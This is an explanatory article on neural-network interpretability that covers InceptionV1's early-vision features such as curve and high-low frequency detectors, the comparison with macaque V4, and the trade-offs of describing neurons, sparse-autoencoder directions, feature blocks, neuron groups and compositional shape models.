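Each filter alone detects only two of the four edges. A unit that adds the outputs of both detects all four, regardless of the exact position or which side is light. ReLU makes this possible, because without it the two sums would always cancel.

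The "complex Gabor" units in conv2d1 use this method. Each has positive weights from several first-layer filters at similar angles, especially filters for the same pattern with dark and light switched. The name comes from complex cells in the visual cortex. Because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, a single weight connects each input channel to each output channel, so there is no spatial arrangement to interpret.

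The toy version of a complex Gabor unit can be described as "an edge or thin line passes through here", which is shorter than the description of either of its inputs. A description of the first filter would also have to specify the position and which side is light. Composition therefore doesn't always make descriptions longer, because a unit's description leaves out the details the unit pools over.

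The rest of conv2d1 includes colour-contrast units that tolerate more variation, Gabor-like units that are less particular about angle, and units for broader patterns.

### Lines, corners and small curves

The next layer, conv2d2, is a 3×3 convolution, so its units can respond to arrangements of the edges detected by the layer below. About a quarter of them are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a Gabor pattern. Others respond to corners, diverging lines or tiny curves, and a single unit responds to very tiny circles. Texture and colour units also become a major part of the layer. Some respond to hatching, others to one colour in the middle of the patch and a different one around it, and a handful to different textures on different sides.

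The shape units all fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shapes. So the description "there's a corner here" has much the same weakness as it did for the toy corner unit, which a single strong stroke could activate.

This layer has the first junction detectors (corners and diverging lines), contour detectors (lines and tiny curves) and clear stripe detectors (hatching and Gabor-like textures). A Gabor filter in conv2d0 is a borderline stripe detector, because its window has room for so few bands. The small curve units don't fit into just one of these groups. Some respond most strongly to several nested curves of increasing radius, which makes them partly stripe detectors. Others, the "combed edges", respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles, so describing them as combs covers a contour, a row of junctions and a set of stripes.

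### Circles, triangles and blurred backgrounds

The variety of features grows considerably in mixed3a. One small-circle unit combines early curve units and the primitive circle detector from conv2d2. Its weights place each curve where it would fall on a circle's outline, with the top arc at the top and the bottom arc at the bottom. Mixed3b also has units for curves that face away from the middle, which the catalogue calls "evolutes". An evolute can have exactly the same arcs as a circle, but in different positions.

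Other units in this layer combine line detectors to respond to triangles. The name "triangle" fits their inputs better than it fits how later layers use them. Later layers often seem to use triangle units and other angle units simply as detectors of several edges, or together with many other units to detect convex boundaries. "Edges at several angles" is therefore a better description than "triangle" for predicting what the next layer does with a triangle unit.

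Nine of the 256 units distinguish black and white from colour. In the one examined in the catalogue, almost all the large weights are negative and come from colour units. Suppose such a unit has a weight of −1 from each colour unit and a bias of 0.5. It outputs 0.5 on a grey patch, and any colour signal of 0.5 or more reduces its output to zero. Its description is "there is no colour here". Someone who looked only at strong positive connections would find almost nothing to describe.

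The least expected family has fifteen units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes them as firing when one side of the patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurry. Examples include a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. Each unit prefers a limited range of angles, and together they cover the full circle. They also fire where the detail changes within a single object, so "object boundary" would be the wrong name.

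The weights could produce these units in at least two ways. They might combine earlier units that already compare two sides, or they might place a general detector of fine detail on one side and a general detector of smoothness on the other. To find out, Schubert and colleagues factorised the connections from conv2d2, approximating many sets of weights with a few shared patterns, and found two groups of inputs. They then drew test images with a single level of detail, turned to different angles. One group responded to fine detail and the other to coarse detail, and the angle made little difference to either.

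The direction comes from the arrangement of the weights. In a simplified example, fine detail has a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and smoothness has the opposite weights. A patch with detail on the left and smoothness on the right scores 1 + 1 = 2. A patch with detail everywhere scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a patch that is smooth everywhere also scores 0. The real weights are nearly this symmetrical.

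One exception is a conv2d2 unit that already compares textures on two sides. If later units used that comparison, its weights should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they use it as one more detector of fine detail. InceptionV1 also reduces its number of channels with a 1×1 convolution before mixed3a, which by itself could make the two groups look unusually clean. Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without that step, so it isn't the whole explanation.

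### Boundaries, and units without a sentence

In mixed3b, the high-low frequency units contribute most to boundary detectors. Of the 20 units with the largest weights from them, eight help detect some kind of boundary. Unit 345, for example, combines several cues for a boundary. Edges, changes of colour, the ends of lines, and high-low frequency units for a vertical division all excite it. The positive weights from those frequency units run along a vertical line, and the unit responds about the same whichever side has the fine detail.

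"A vertical boundary between two things runs through here" describes this unit better than any list of its inputs. The cues add up, so no single cue has to be present, and a strong change of colour can make up for the absence of blur. Joining the cues with "and" would make the description too narrow, while "or" would make it too broad because one weak cue may not be enough.

The layer also has units for many shapes made from curves, including spirals, S-shapes, circles, double curves and divots. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) counts 30 curve-related units among the layer's 480, about 6%. The paper also provides a check on the families, which the catalogue's compilers call ad hoc. They suspect that some families are real, but describe many others as categories of convenience or say they have low confidence in them. Each of these layers consists of four branches that can't exchange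 information until the layer ends, yet all 30 curve-related units are in one branch, which holds only 96 of the 480 units. In mixed3a, all nine black-and-white units are in a branch of 32.

Voss and colleagues put the probability of the curve result arising by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. They point out that these branches also have larger filters than the others, which complicates the result. But filter size alone would not explain why the corresponding branch of mixed3a contains colour units and no curves, although the two layers have fairly similar features at the same scale. This is decent evidence that "curve-related" corresponds to a real division in the network, but it provides no such evidence for the families that are spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives examples of branch specialisation in each of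 the later layers from mixed4a to mixed4e.

Many other units in mixed3b have no good description. They respond to something more complex than a line or a patch of green, but not yet to one kind of object. Some seem to be partway to detecting certain animal body parts but still respond to many other things. A longer list of shapes or objects probably wouldn't help much in describing these units. The layer also contains units that can be named, including early head detectors and units for fur that parts like the hair on a person's head.

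### Ten curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b are the most thoroughly tested family in the catalogue. There are ten, so if they were evenly spaced around the circle they would be 36 degrees apart. Each responds to lines and boundaries that curve in its preferred direction, ideally with a radius of about 60 pixels. To the seven lines of evidence that Olah and colleagues give for the name, the team's closer study of a single unit, number 379, adds a test with drawn angles. The separate tests are useful because they exclude different mistakes:

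| Evidence | Finding | Mistake it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | They always contain curves, even when the program also rewards variety | The unit responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
| Photographs at every strength | Weaker activations go with flat, tilted or otherwise imperfect curves | Only the strongest activations have to do with curves |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit stops firing, the next one starts | Each unit has its own unrelated favourites |
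| Drawn curves | The best ones activate the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average | The unit needs a particular object or texture |
| Drawn angles | Responses grow as the angle becomes rounder | Any shape with a piece in the right direction works equally well |
| Incoming weights | The large weights spell out a method for detecting curves | There is a second strong cause of firing |
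| Outgoing weights | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the output | Later layers ignore the response to curves |
| Handmade copy | Weights set by hand give similar responses | The account of the weights leaves out something essential |

The drawn curves are particularly helpful because many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks, so anyone who used only those photographs could reasonably have called it a clock detector. A plain drawn arc, which has no numerals or hands, activates the unit more than almost anything in the dataset.

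Curves more than 45 degrees from unit 379's preferred angle produced the most negative sums before ReLU, so they suppress the unit. Most image patches leave it well below its threshold, and the average sum is about −200.

Curve units also fit their name better in later layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while those in mixed3b do not.

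A sentence such as "a curve facing up and to the left, with a radius of about 60 pixels" leaves out a good deal. The units respond to a wide range of radii, and to a wider range of angles for tight curves than for shallow ones, which makes sense because a tight curve contains more directions. Even a straight edge at a matching orientation excites them a little. They also respond slightly more when short lines meet the curve at right angles, like the marks around the rim of a clock. The team suggested several explanations, including clocks, wheel spokes and a shortcut in how the weights detect contrast, but did not settle on one.

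Sometimes a barely visible change in a drawn curve shifts the activation by several standard deviations. This is hard to capture in words, because a person would describe the two drawings in the same way. From the word "curve", a reader can tell which images generally produce high activations, but not when the activation will suddenly drop.

The handmade copy is probably the most demanding of the tests, because it requires someone to specify every step. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that these artificial units approximate the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. The comparison shows that the explanation is sufficient for curve detection. Because it used drawn curves, it is weaker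 evidence of what the original units do on a cluttered photograph, where their many small weights may matter more.

Similar units appear in other networks. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but call their evidence for shared features anecdotal. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in three other networks, 29 to 33% of the way through the layers, compared with about 33% in InceptionV1. The detectors they analysed had the same two components. This similarity may not extend to every network, as Olah mentions that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn features that track anything meaningful.

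### Curves and corners in a monkey's visual cortex

The macaque brain also separates curves from corners at an intermediate stage. In *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021) used a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal of activity to record 535 neurons in two awake monkeys as they looked at bars, corners and curves at eight orientations. Of these neurons, 346 (65%) responded significantly more strongly to curves and corners than to bars, and only eight preferred bars. Neurons less than about 300 micrometres apart tended to have similar preferences, so V4 contains small patches for curves and others for corners.

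The researchers then tested whether "curve" was the right word. Curves and corners both contain several orientations, so a neuron might respond to that mixture rather than to the curve. Neurons that strongly preferred smooth curves responded weakly to drawn segments of a hexagon, which resemble curves but have straight sides and sharp bends. Across all the neurons, preference for curves over corners correlated with preference for curves over hexagon segments (0.72), so the description should include smoothness. The drawn angles gave a similar result in InceptionV1, where rounder shapes produced stronger responses.

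The patches in V4 are only loosely comparable to the single branch that holds all of mixed3b's curve-related units, though Jiang and colleagues do cite the work on artificial curve detectors as a parallel. They chose where to record so as to include patches for both curves and corners, so the 65% figure is weak evidence about V4 as a whole. They also can't trace the connections between neurons, whereas a researcher can follow every connection from a curve unit in InceptionV1 back to the pixels. They note that corner selectivity might emerge from neurons in area V2 that respond to combinations of orientations, and that nearby neurons or other areas may also shape the response, but their imaging is too slow to settle the matter.

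### How much had a description in 2020

Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the five layers of the catalogue, the team understood about 845 of the 1,056 units in those layers this well, and about 2,155 (24%) of the remaining 9,000 or so. By this estimate, a unit in the first five layers was more than three times as likely to be well understood as a later one.

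These figures measure the researchers' confidence and don't come from testing written descriptions on new images. The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors, the two families tested in detail above, make up about 2% of the catalogue. For most of the other units, the evidence that a name is accurate is optimised images, top photographs and a look at the largest weights. That is more evidence than top photographs alone, and the naming methods for later layers usually lack the check on weights, but it isn't enough to call a layer readable. Olah himself said that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

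The catalogue's names also depend on the team's decision to describe one unit at a time, which they made for convenience. The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps in the circle of orientations. Units that respond to curves in two different directions help fill these gaps, but researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers found additional curve features that no single unit had revealed. They also found that some units with no apparent meaning contribute to meaningful features.

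## Neurons, directions or groups: what the sentence should be about

The catalogue of InceptionV1 has one entry per unit, which works badly when a unit responds to unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The description "dogs, violins or oceans" might pass a test of precision and recall, but it would explain little about the next layer. A later unit couldn't detect orchestras from this unit alone, because a beach might also activate it strongly. If the network does distinguish violins from beaches, the difference must lie in how several units respond together, so the sentence may have to describe something other than a single unit.

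### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has to record three features with only two units, whose activations can be negative. A dog produces 0.87 in unit 1 and 0.5 in unit 2, a violin produces −0.87 and 0.5, and an ocean produces 0 and −1. These three directions are 120 degrees apart. When a picture contains two of these things, their activations add.

A unit in the next layer detects a feature by using the feature's two numbers as weights and applying ReLU. For a picture of a dog, the dog reading is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The violin reading is −0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

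| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Violin reading | Ocean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| violin | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ocean | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog and violin | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is polysemantic, since dogs and violins activate it equally, but the next layer can still distinguish them. However, features that are active at the same time interfere with each other. Any two come out at half strength, and all three cancel completely, so the arrangement only works if few features are active at a time.

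This is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general form as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the layer's list of activations, the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of units, and nearly all the a's are zero on any one input. That trained networks work this way is a hypothesis.

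There is still a case for describing single neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with single neurons, and everyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons. Bau and colleagues found that mixing a layer's units destroys most of their matches with concepts.

A single neuron may not be the best subject for the sentence, even in early layers. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared the 256 neurons of an early ResNet50 layer with 256 directions found by clustering the layer's activations. They scored each by how alike its five most activating images look. The directions scored higher than the neurons, even when they were built only from the more interpretable half of the neurons. Five top images are weak evidence about recall, but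 the directions also did better in a further test with less strongly activating images.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the f's from activations alone. In the form that Korznikov and colleagues give, it has two steps and a training objective:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first step uses a function f, such as ReLU, to turn the activations x into a longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one learned feature. The second step multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activations as x̂. The loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, averaged over many inputs, plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z. The expansion factor is the length of z divided by the length of x.

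The sparsity setting λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes each active feature. For a single feature whose direction has length 1 and which is present with strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets zero. A higher λ therefore leaves fewer active features, but it also erases weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. Many newer SAEs instead fix the number of active features with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

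Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the five layers of the catalogue. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the branch with the curve units and had an expansion factor of 8, so it represented 96 units with 768 features. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation rather than only the strongest. Some features matched the known curve units, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations where no unit did.

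The SAEs also separated features that single units had combined. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which could not be categorised in the catalogue, splits into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side. It splits into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same angle.

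Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different directions. It split into a left curve, a right curve and a leftover "double curve". The split depended heavily on λ. When Gorton raised λ, the double curve's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the other two rose.

A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose a left curve produces activations of (1, 1) in two units and a right curve produces (1, −1). An SAE could use one direction, (1, 0), for what the curves share and others for what differs, so its feature activations would sum to 1 + 1 = 2 for each curve. With a dedicated direction for each curve, the sum is only √2, or about 1.41. The higher λ is, the more this smaller sum favors dedicated directions. That is the desired result for unit 359, but the same effect can split a feature that people would rather keep whole.

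Gorton calls the study a very early report and doesn't claim to show systematically that the examples are typical. A later appendix corrects one of its assumptions. In SAEs trained on all of mixed3b, no feature lies entirely in the curve branch, and even the most concentrated features have about 20% of their positive weights elsewhere. An SAE trained on one branch will therefore miss some features.

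Bozoukov followed this up by training on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, with TopK, k = 32 and an expansion factor of 16. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4b, most of the features Bozoukov found represented animals in particular positions or poses, such as facing left. In the same branch of mixed4d and mixed4e, they more often represented particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in the 1×1 branch. The specialisation is partial, since the 5×5 branch of mixed4d accounts for roughly 40–60% of each animal-part feature. Nobody has sorted all the features of any of these layers, so these examples are not a second catalogue.

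### One block for a family of features

Even with its gaps filled, a list of curve features describes orientation awkwardly, because orientation changes smoothly and an SAE has to cut it into slices. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should name subspaces of several dimensions instead, and proposes Block-Sparse Featurizers to find them. These work like an SAE, except that they group the entries of z into blocks and keep or discard each block as a whole, so an SAE is the special case where every block has one entry. The simplest version keeps the k blocks with the greatest length, where the length of a block (z₁, z₂) is √(z₁² + z₂²).

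A block provides two pieces of information, its length and its direction. If a two-number block represents curves, its length can give the curve's strength and its angle the curve's orientation. The values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.4) then represent the same orientation, but the second curve is half as strong. The block's description is "a curve at any orientation", plus a rule for reading the orientation from the angle.

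Blocks also give a shorter code. If one of ten two-direction blocks is active, identifying it takes about 3.3 bits. An SAE with the same 20 directions, two of them active, has 190 possible pairs, so identifying the active pair takes about 7.6 bits. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe activations in DINOv3, a large image network, including the bits for the values and the remaining error. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used about three.

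Fel and colleagues drew curves at every orientation for InceptionV1, and a single block stayed active for all of them. As the curve turns, the block's activity traces a more complex shape than a circle. One component goes through a single cycle per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. Another repeats every 180 degrees (18%), and a third every 120 degrees (12%). A unit that reads only the second component responds equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues give this as the reason some of the catalogue's curve units respond to both.

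Another test used artificial activations, made by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This comparison favours blocks because the artificial data follow the assumption that blocks are based on.

A more serious worry is that a block may hold several features. Wheels, windows and number plates often occur together, so a three-dimensional block could hold all three and save bits in the same way. One block in DINOv3 runs from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and it isn't obvious whether that is one concept or two. A block also has no preferred axes, so researchers have to choose some before they can describe "its first coordinate". The curve block is convincing because researchers already knew that orientation forms a circle. In a less familiar case, they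 would have to vary the input step by step and check that the position in the block changes with it. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, shows a plausible candidate for such a test, a block in which the position shifts smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top.

### Groups of neurons

An SAE direction can involve every unit in the layer a little. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead look for small sets of neurons that fire together in the MLP layers of language models. They put the activations into a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximate it as a product:

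A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a list of neurons with a weight for each. Y records how much each feature contributes to each token and can't contain negative numbers, so one feature can't be subtracted to cancel another. After each update, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, which leaves a short list of neurons. Researchers can read the text that activates a feature directly from Y, and can work out the feature's effect on the model by taking a weighted sum of what its neurons write to the output.

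The argument for groups is that they are made of the network's own neurons, while an SAE learns its directions from scratch. Groups also suggest how one neuron contributes to several features. The features for different weekdays share a core of neurons, and each also has a few neurons that promote or suppress that day. A core neuron would need a general description, while a day-specific neuron might need a narrow one. Repeating the factorisation on the features merges those for JavaScript and Python into a feature for programming.

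More than 75% of the groups responded more to sentences written to match their descriptions than to neutral ones, much the same lenient test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. On this test they did about as well as large published SAEs, and they did better when the researchers amplified features to steer the model's writing. But the factorisations have only 100 to 400 features per layer, so they may leave out a great deal. In a test on DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3, Bağcı and colleagues found that factorisation of this general type captured only 57% of the variation in a layer's activations. (They didn't test the sparse version that Shafran and colleagues use on language models.)

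### Splitting the neuron

Bağcı and colleagues propose keeping the neuron but dividing it into subunits, one for each thing it responds to. Their method, DUNE, has four steps:

1. Find the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each region, multiply each input from the layer below by its weight, which shows what caused the activation. Then group regions with similar causes.
3. Create a subunit for each group. If an input matters mainly to one group, its subunit gets the whole weight, and otherwise the subunits share it.
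4. Add the subunits together to get the original neuron back.

A neuron might have a weight of 2 from "fur", 2 from "strings" and 1 from "brown", with a bias of −1. Its dog subunit then has a weight of 2 from fur and 0.5 from brown, with a bias of −0.5. Its violin subunit has a weight of 2 from strings and 0.5 from brown, also with a bias of −0.5. For a brown dog (fur 1, brown 1), the neuron's value is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, the dog subunit's is 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the violin subunit's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For any picture, the two subunits add up to the neuron's value before ReLU.

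The table gives results for a layer of DINOv2. Coherence measures how similar the top images are. Predictability measures how well one concept predicts activations, including weak ones, over the whole image set.

| What gets the description | Coherence | Predictability | Variation kept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |
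| TopK SAE features | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Factorised groups | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57.2% | 78.3% |

The 100% is no evidence that DUNE has divided a neuron correctly, since any division of the weights adds up to the original. The evidence is in the first two columns, where the subunits are well ahead of the neurons. (Three AI judges who looked at the top images put the factorised groups first and DUNE second.)

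DUNE also handles each neuron separately, so a feature in superposition stays spread across several neurons. In the two-unit example, both units carry part of "dog", and splitting them could produce two subunits with the same name. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy. The method so far covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, which excludes the 5×5 weights behind the curve units.

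### Ordering features by kind

SAEs can also arrange their features in a tree. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), each feature of a top-level SAE has its own small SAE, which runs only when that parent feature is active and activates at most one child feature. The activations for "corgi" are the direction for "dog" plus a correction for the breed. Because a child can't be active without its parent, this design addresses the problem Tian and colleagues described, where a "math" feature fails to activate on texts about algebra.

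On the language model Gemma 2-2B, the tree reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features, and fewer of its features had such gaps. One top-level feature covers marriage, with child features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

This tree is a hierarchy of kinds, where the specific feature requires the general one, since a corgi is always a dog. The implication is reversed in a hierarchy of parts, where the larger feature requires the smaller one. A window always has corners, but a corner needn't belong to a window. The tree also doesn't represent the positions of parts, and because it covers a single layer, it can't show how that layer computes its features from the layer below.

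The hierarchy is loose even as a tree of kinds. Muchane and colleagues report a "Bay Area" feature with "Stanford" under it, but Stanford is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area. The design only requires that the child never fires without the parent, and many relations besides "is a kind of" meet that condition.

### Readable features from random networks

If SAE features are readable because a network has learned something meaningful, they should be much less readable in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the result, and had a language model describe 100 features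 from each SAE. They then tested how well the descriptions predicted which words activate each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every word received new random numbers each time it appeared.

The equation for superposition helps explain this. If x is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives the same sum with each direction f replaced by Wf. Random weights change the directions but still leave only a few active at a time, so structure in the input survives. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

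Heap and colleagues report several differences between trained and random networks, and they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained ones. In trained models, features in later layers activate on a wider range of words, whereas features of random models mostly stay tied to one or a few words. The scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the input in the way that word meanings are. Because of the warning, Muchane and colleagues tested for specific faults instead of relying on general scores.

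This result complicates the question of readable layers, because "the word 'pit'" can be a true description of a feature even in a random network. A layer could therefore count as readable without having computed anything of interest, and we could detect this only by checking its effect on later layers.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each learned direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, SAEs with such restrictions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a similarity of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, and the SAEs had at least 73,728 directions to adjust.

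Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. It stored 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, in 100 dimensions. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Lists that change

Larger SAEs also tend to split features. Where a small SAE has one feature for dogs, a larger one may have several for breeds. Splitting is expected when features form a continuous family. For example, eight directions divide the circle of curve orientations into 45-degree slices, sixteen divide it into 22.5-degree slices, and neither division is more correct. "Curves at every orientation" describes both, so the description of the family can stay the same when the set of directions changes. A tree can do something similar for breeds,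 since adding child features doesn't change the parent's description.

An SAE's list of features can also change when its size stays the same, and neither remedy explains why. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Older SAEs that use the λ penalty had more features in common than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses. A sentence about an SAE feature can still be true of the network, but a researcher who trains a new SAE may not find that feature in it.

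## Models whose features are defined as arrangements of simpler features

In a compositional model, the list of features is part of the model, whereas an SAE's list comes from an analysis that researchers add after training. Each feature in a compositional model consists of a few features from the layer below, their relative positions, and a limit on how far each can shift. The definition reads almost like a sentence, such as "a vertical edge, with a horizontal edge about four pixels to the right of its lower end".

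Yuille and Mottaghi (2013) illustrate this with the letters T and L in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*. Both letters consist of one horizontal and one vertical bar, so their definitions differ only in the bars' relative positions and how much those positions can vary. The model records the letter's position coarsely because the layer below already records where each bar is.

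An ordinary unit has a weight for every feature of the layer below at every position in its window. A 5×5 window over 160 features needs 4,000 weights, and the unit adds all the weighted inputs into a single sum. Fidler, Boben and Leonardis, in *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Representations of Object Structure*, argue that this makes it hard to trace what caused a response, especially when the window contains pieces of several objects. A compositional feature refers to only a few parts, and we can trace those parts down to the pixels.

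### A vocabulary of shapes

Fidler, Boben and Leonardis (2014), in *Learning a Hierarchical Compositional Shape Vocabulary for Multi-class Object Representation*, describe a system that learns contour shapes from photographs, layer by layer. The lowest layer contains short pieces of contour at six orientations, which the researchers chose in advance. Every feature above it is a "composition" of at most ten parts. One part serves as the reference, and for each of the others the model stores an average offset μ from the reference and a spread Σ. The score of a composition is a product over its parts:

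score = ∏ (part's own score) × exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the part's actual offset. The program looks for each part at nearby positions and keeps the best one.

Suppose an L-corner has a vertical edge, which is its reference and scores 0.9, and a horizontal edge, which scores 0.8. The spread has a standard deviation of two pixels in every direction.

| Where the horizontal edge is | Exponential factor | Score of the corner |
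|---|---|---|
| exactly where expected | 1 | 0.72 |
| two pixels away | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| six pixels away | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Scores can't exceed 1, and they multiply, so a strong vertical edge can't make up for a missing horizontal one. The toy corner unit adds its inputs instead, so a single strong stroke could activate it.

Multiplication alone doesn't exclude extra lines, so a composition of two short horizontal edges also matches an image that contains three. A composition can exclude them with "repulsive" parts, which act like negative weights. A repulsive part multiplies the score by 0.1 × (1 − s), where s is the score of the unwanted feature. If the two wanted edges and the third edge all score 1, the three-edge composition gets 1 and the two-edge composition gets 0. If the third edge scores only 0.05, the three-edge composition gets 0.05 and the two-edge composition gets the higher score,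 0.095. Similarly, a handle is a repulsive part for "cup", because a handle indicates a mug.

To learn a new layer, the program goes through five steps:

1. For every pair of features in the layer below, it counts how often one occurs at each offset from the other, within a limited distance.
2. It finds the peaks in these counts. Each peak becomes a two-part composition, with μ and Σ fitted to the peak.
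3. It combines two-part compositions that share a reference part and often occur together. The parts can barely overlap.
4. It selects a small set of these candidates. A candidate gains credit for the nearby edges it accounts for and loses some for each part it has. The program picks the best one, discounts whatever that one already explains, and repeats. It then tries random swaps, additions and removals.
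5. It groups compositions that detect nearly the same shape in different ways. For example, a rectangle can consist of two pairs of parallel lines or of four right angles. The group's score is that of its best member.

The program then refits the offsets and spreads. From layer 2 upwards, it halves the grid's resolution after each layer, so the same search distance covers more of the image in the next layer. Fidler and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure relies on several heuristics and may not find the best vocabulary.

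| Layer | What it learns from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | contour pieces at 6 orientations |
| 2 and 3 | 1,500 unlabelled photographs | 160 and 553 compositions, including corners, curves, ends of lines, and T- and L-junctions |
| 4 and 5 | boxes around labelled objects, one class at a time | larger shapes, increasingly specific to one class |
| 6 | the same boxes | whole outlines, each for one view or pose |
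| Class | the same boxes | one entry per class, which groups its outlines |

The model learned junction and contour detectors in layers 2 and 3 without labels or a classification goal, because junctions and contours are common in photographs. This is evidence that the similar units in InceptionV1 reflect the structure of images as well as the task it was trained on.

In this model, each feature is defined by its parts, so its definition explains exactly how the model computes it. A short name such as "L-junction" is less certain because it is a person's interpretation of a composition's average shape. Fidler and colleagues show these shapes for some compositions, but they didn't write a sentence describing each of the 553 compositions in layer 3 or test any such sentence on new photographs, so the layer isn't yet readable in the strict sense.

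### Why sharing keeps the vocabulary small

If parts combine freely, the number of possible features grows very quickly, and a reader can't use a list of a billion definitions, even short ones. Compositional models avoid this problem partly by keeping only frequent arrangements and partly by reusing them. Yuille and Mottaghi's analysis shows how much reuse can save.

One example is a four-level hierarchy that recognises 256 objects. Each feature has two parts, and each level keeps a quarter of the positions of the level below.

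| Level | Features in a shared vocabulary | Features in one object | Share of image positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 64 | 2 | 1/64 |
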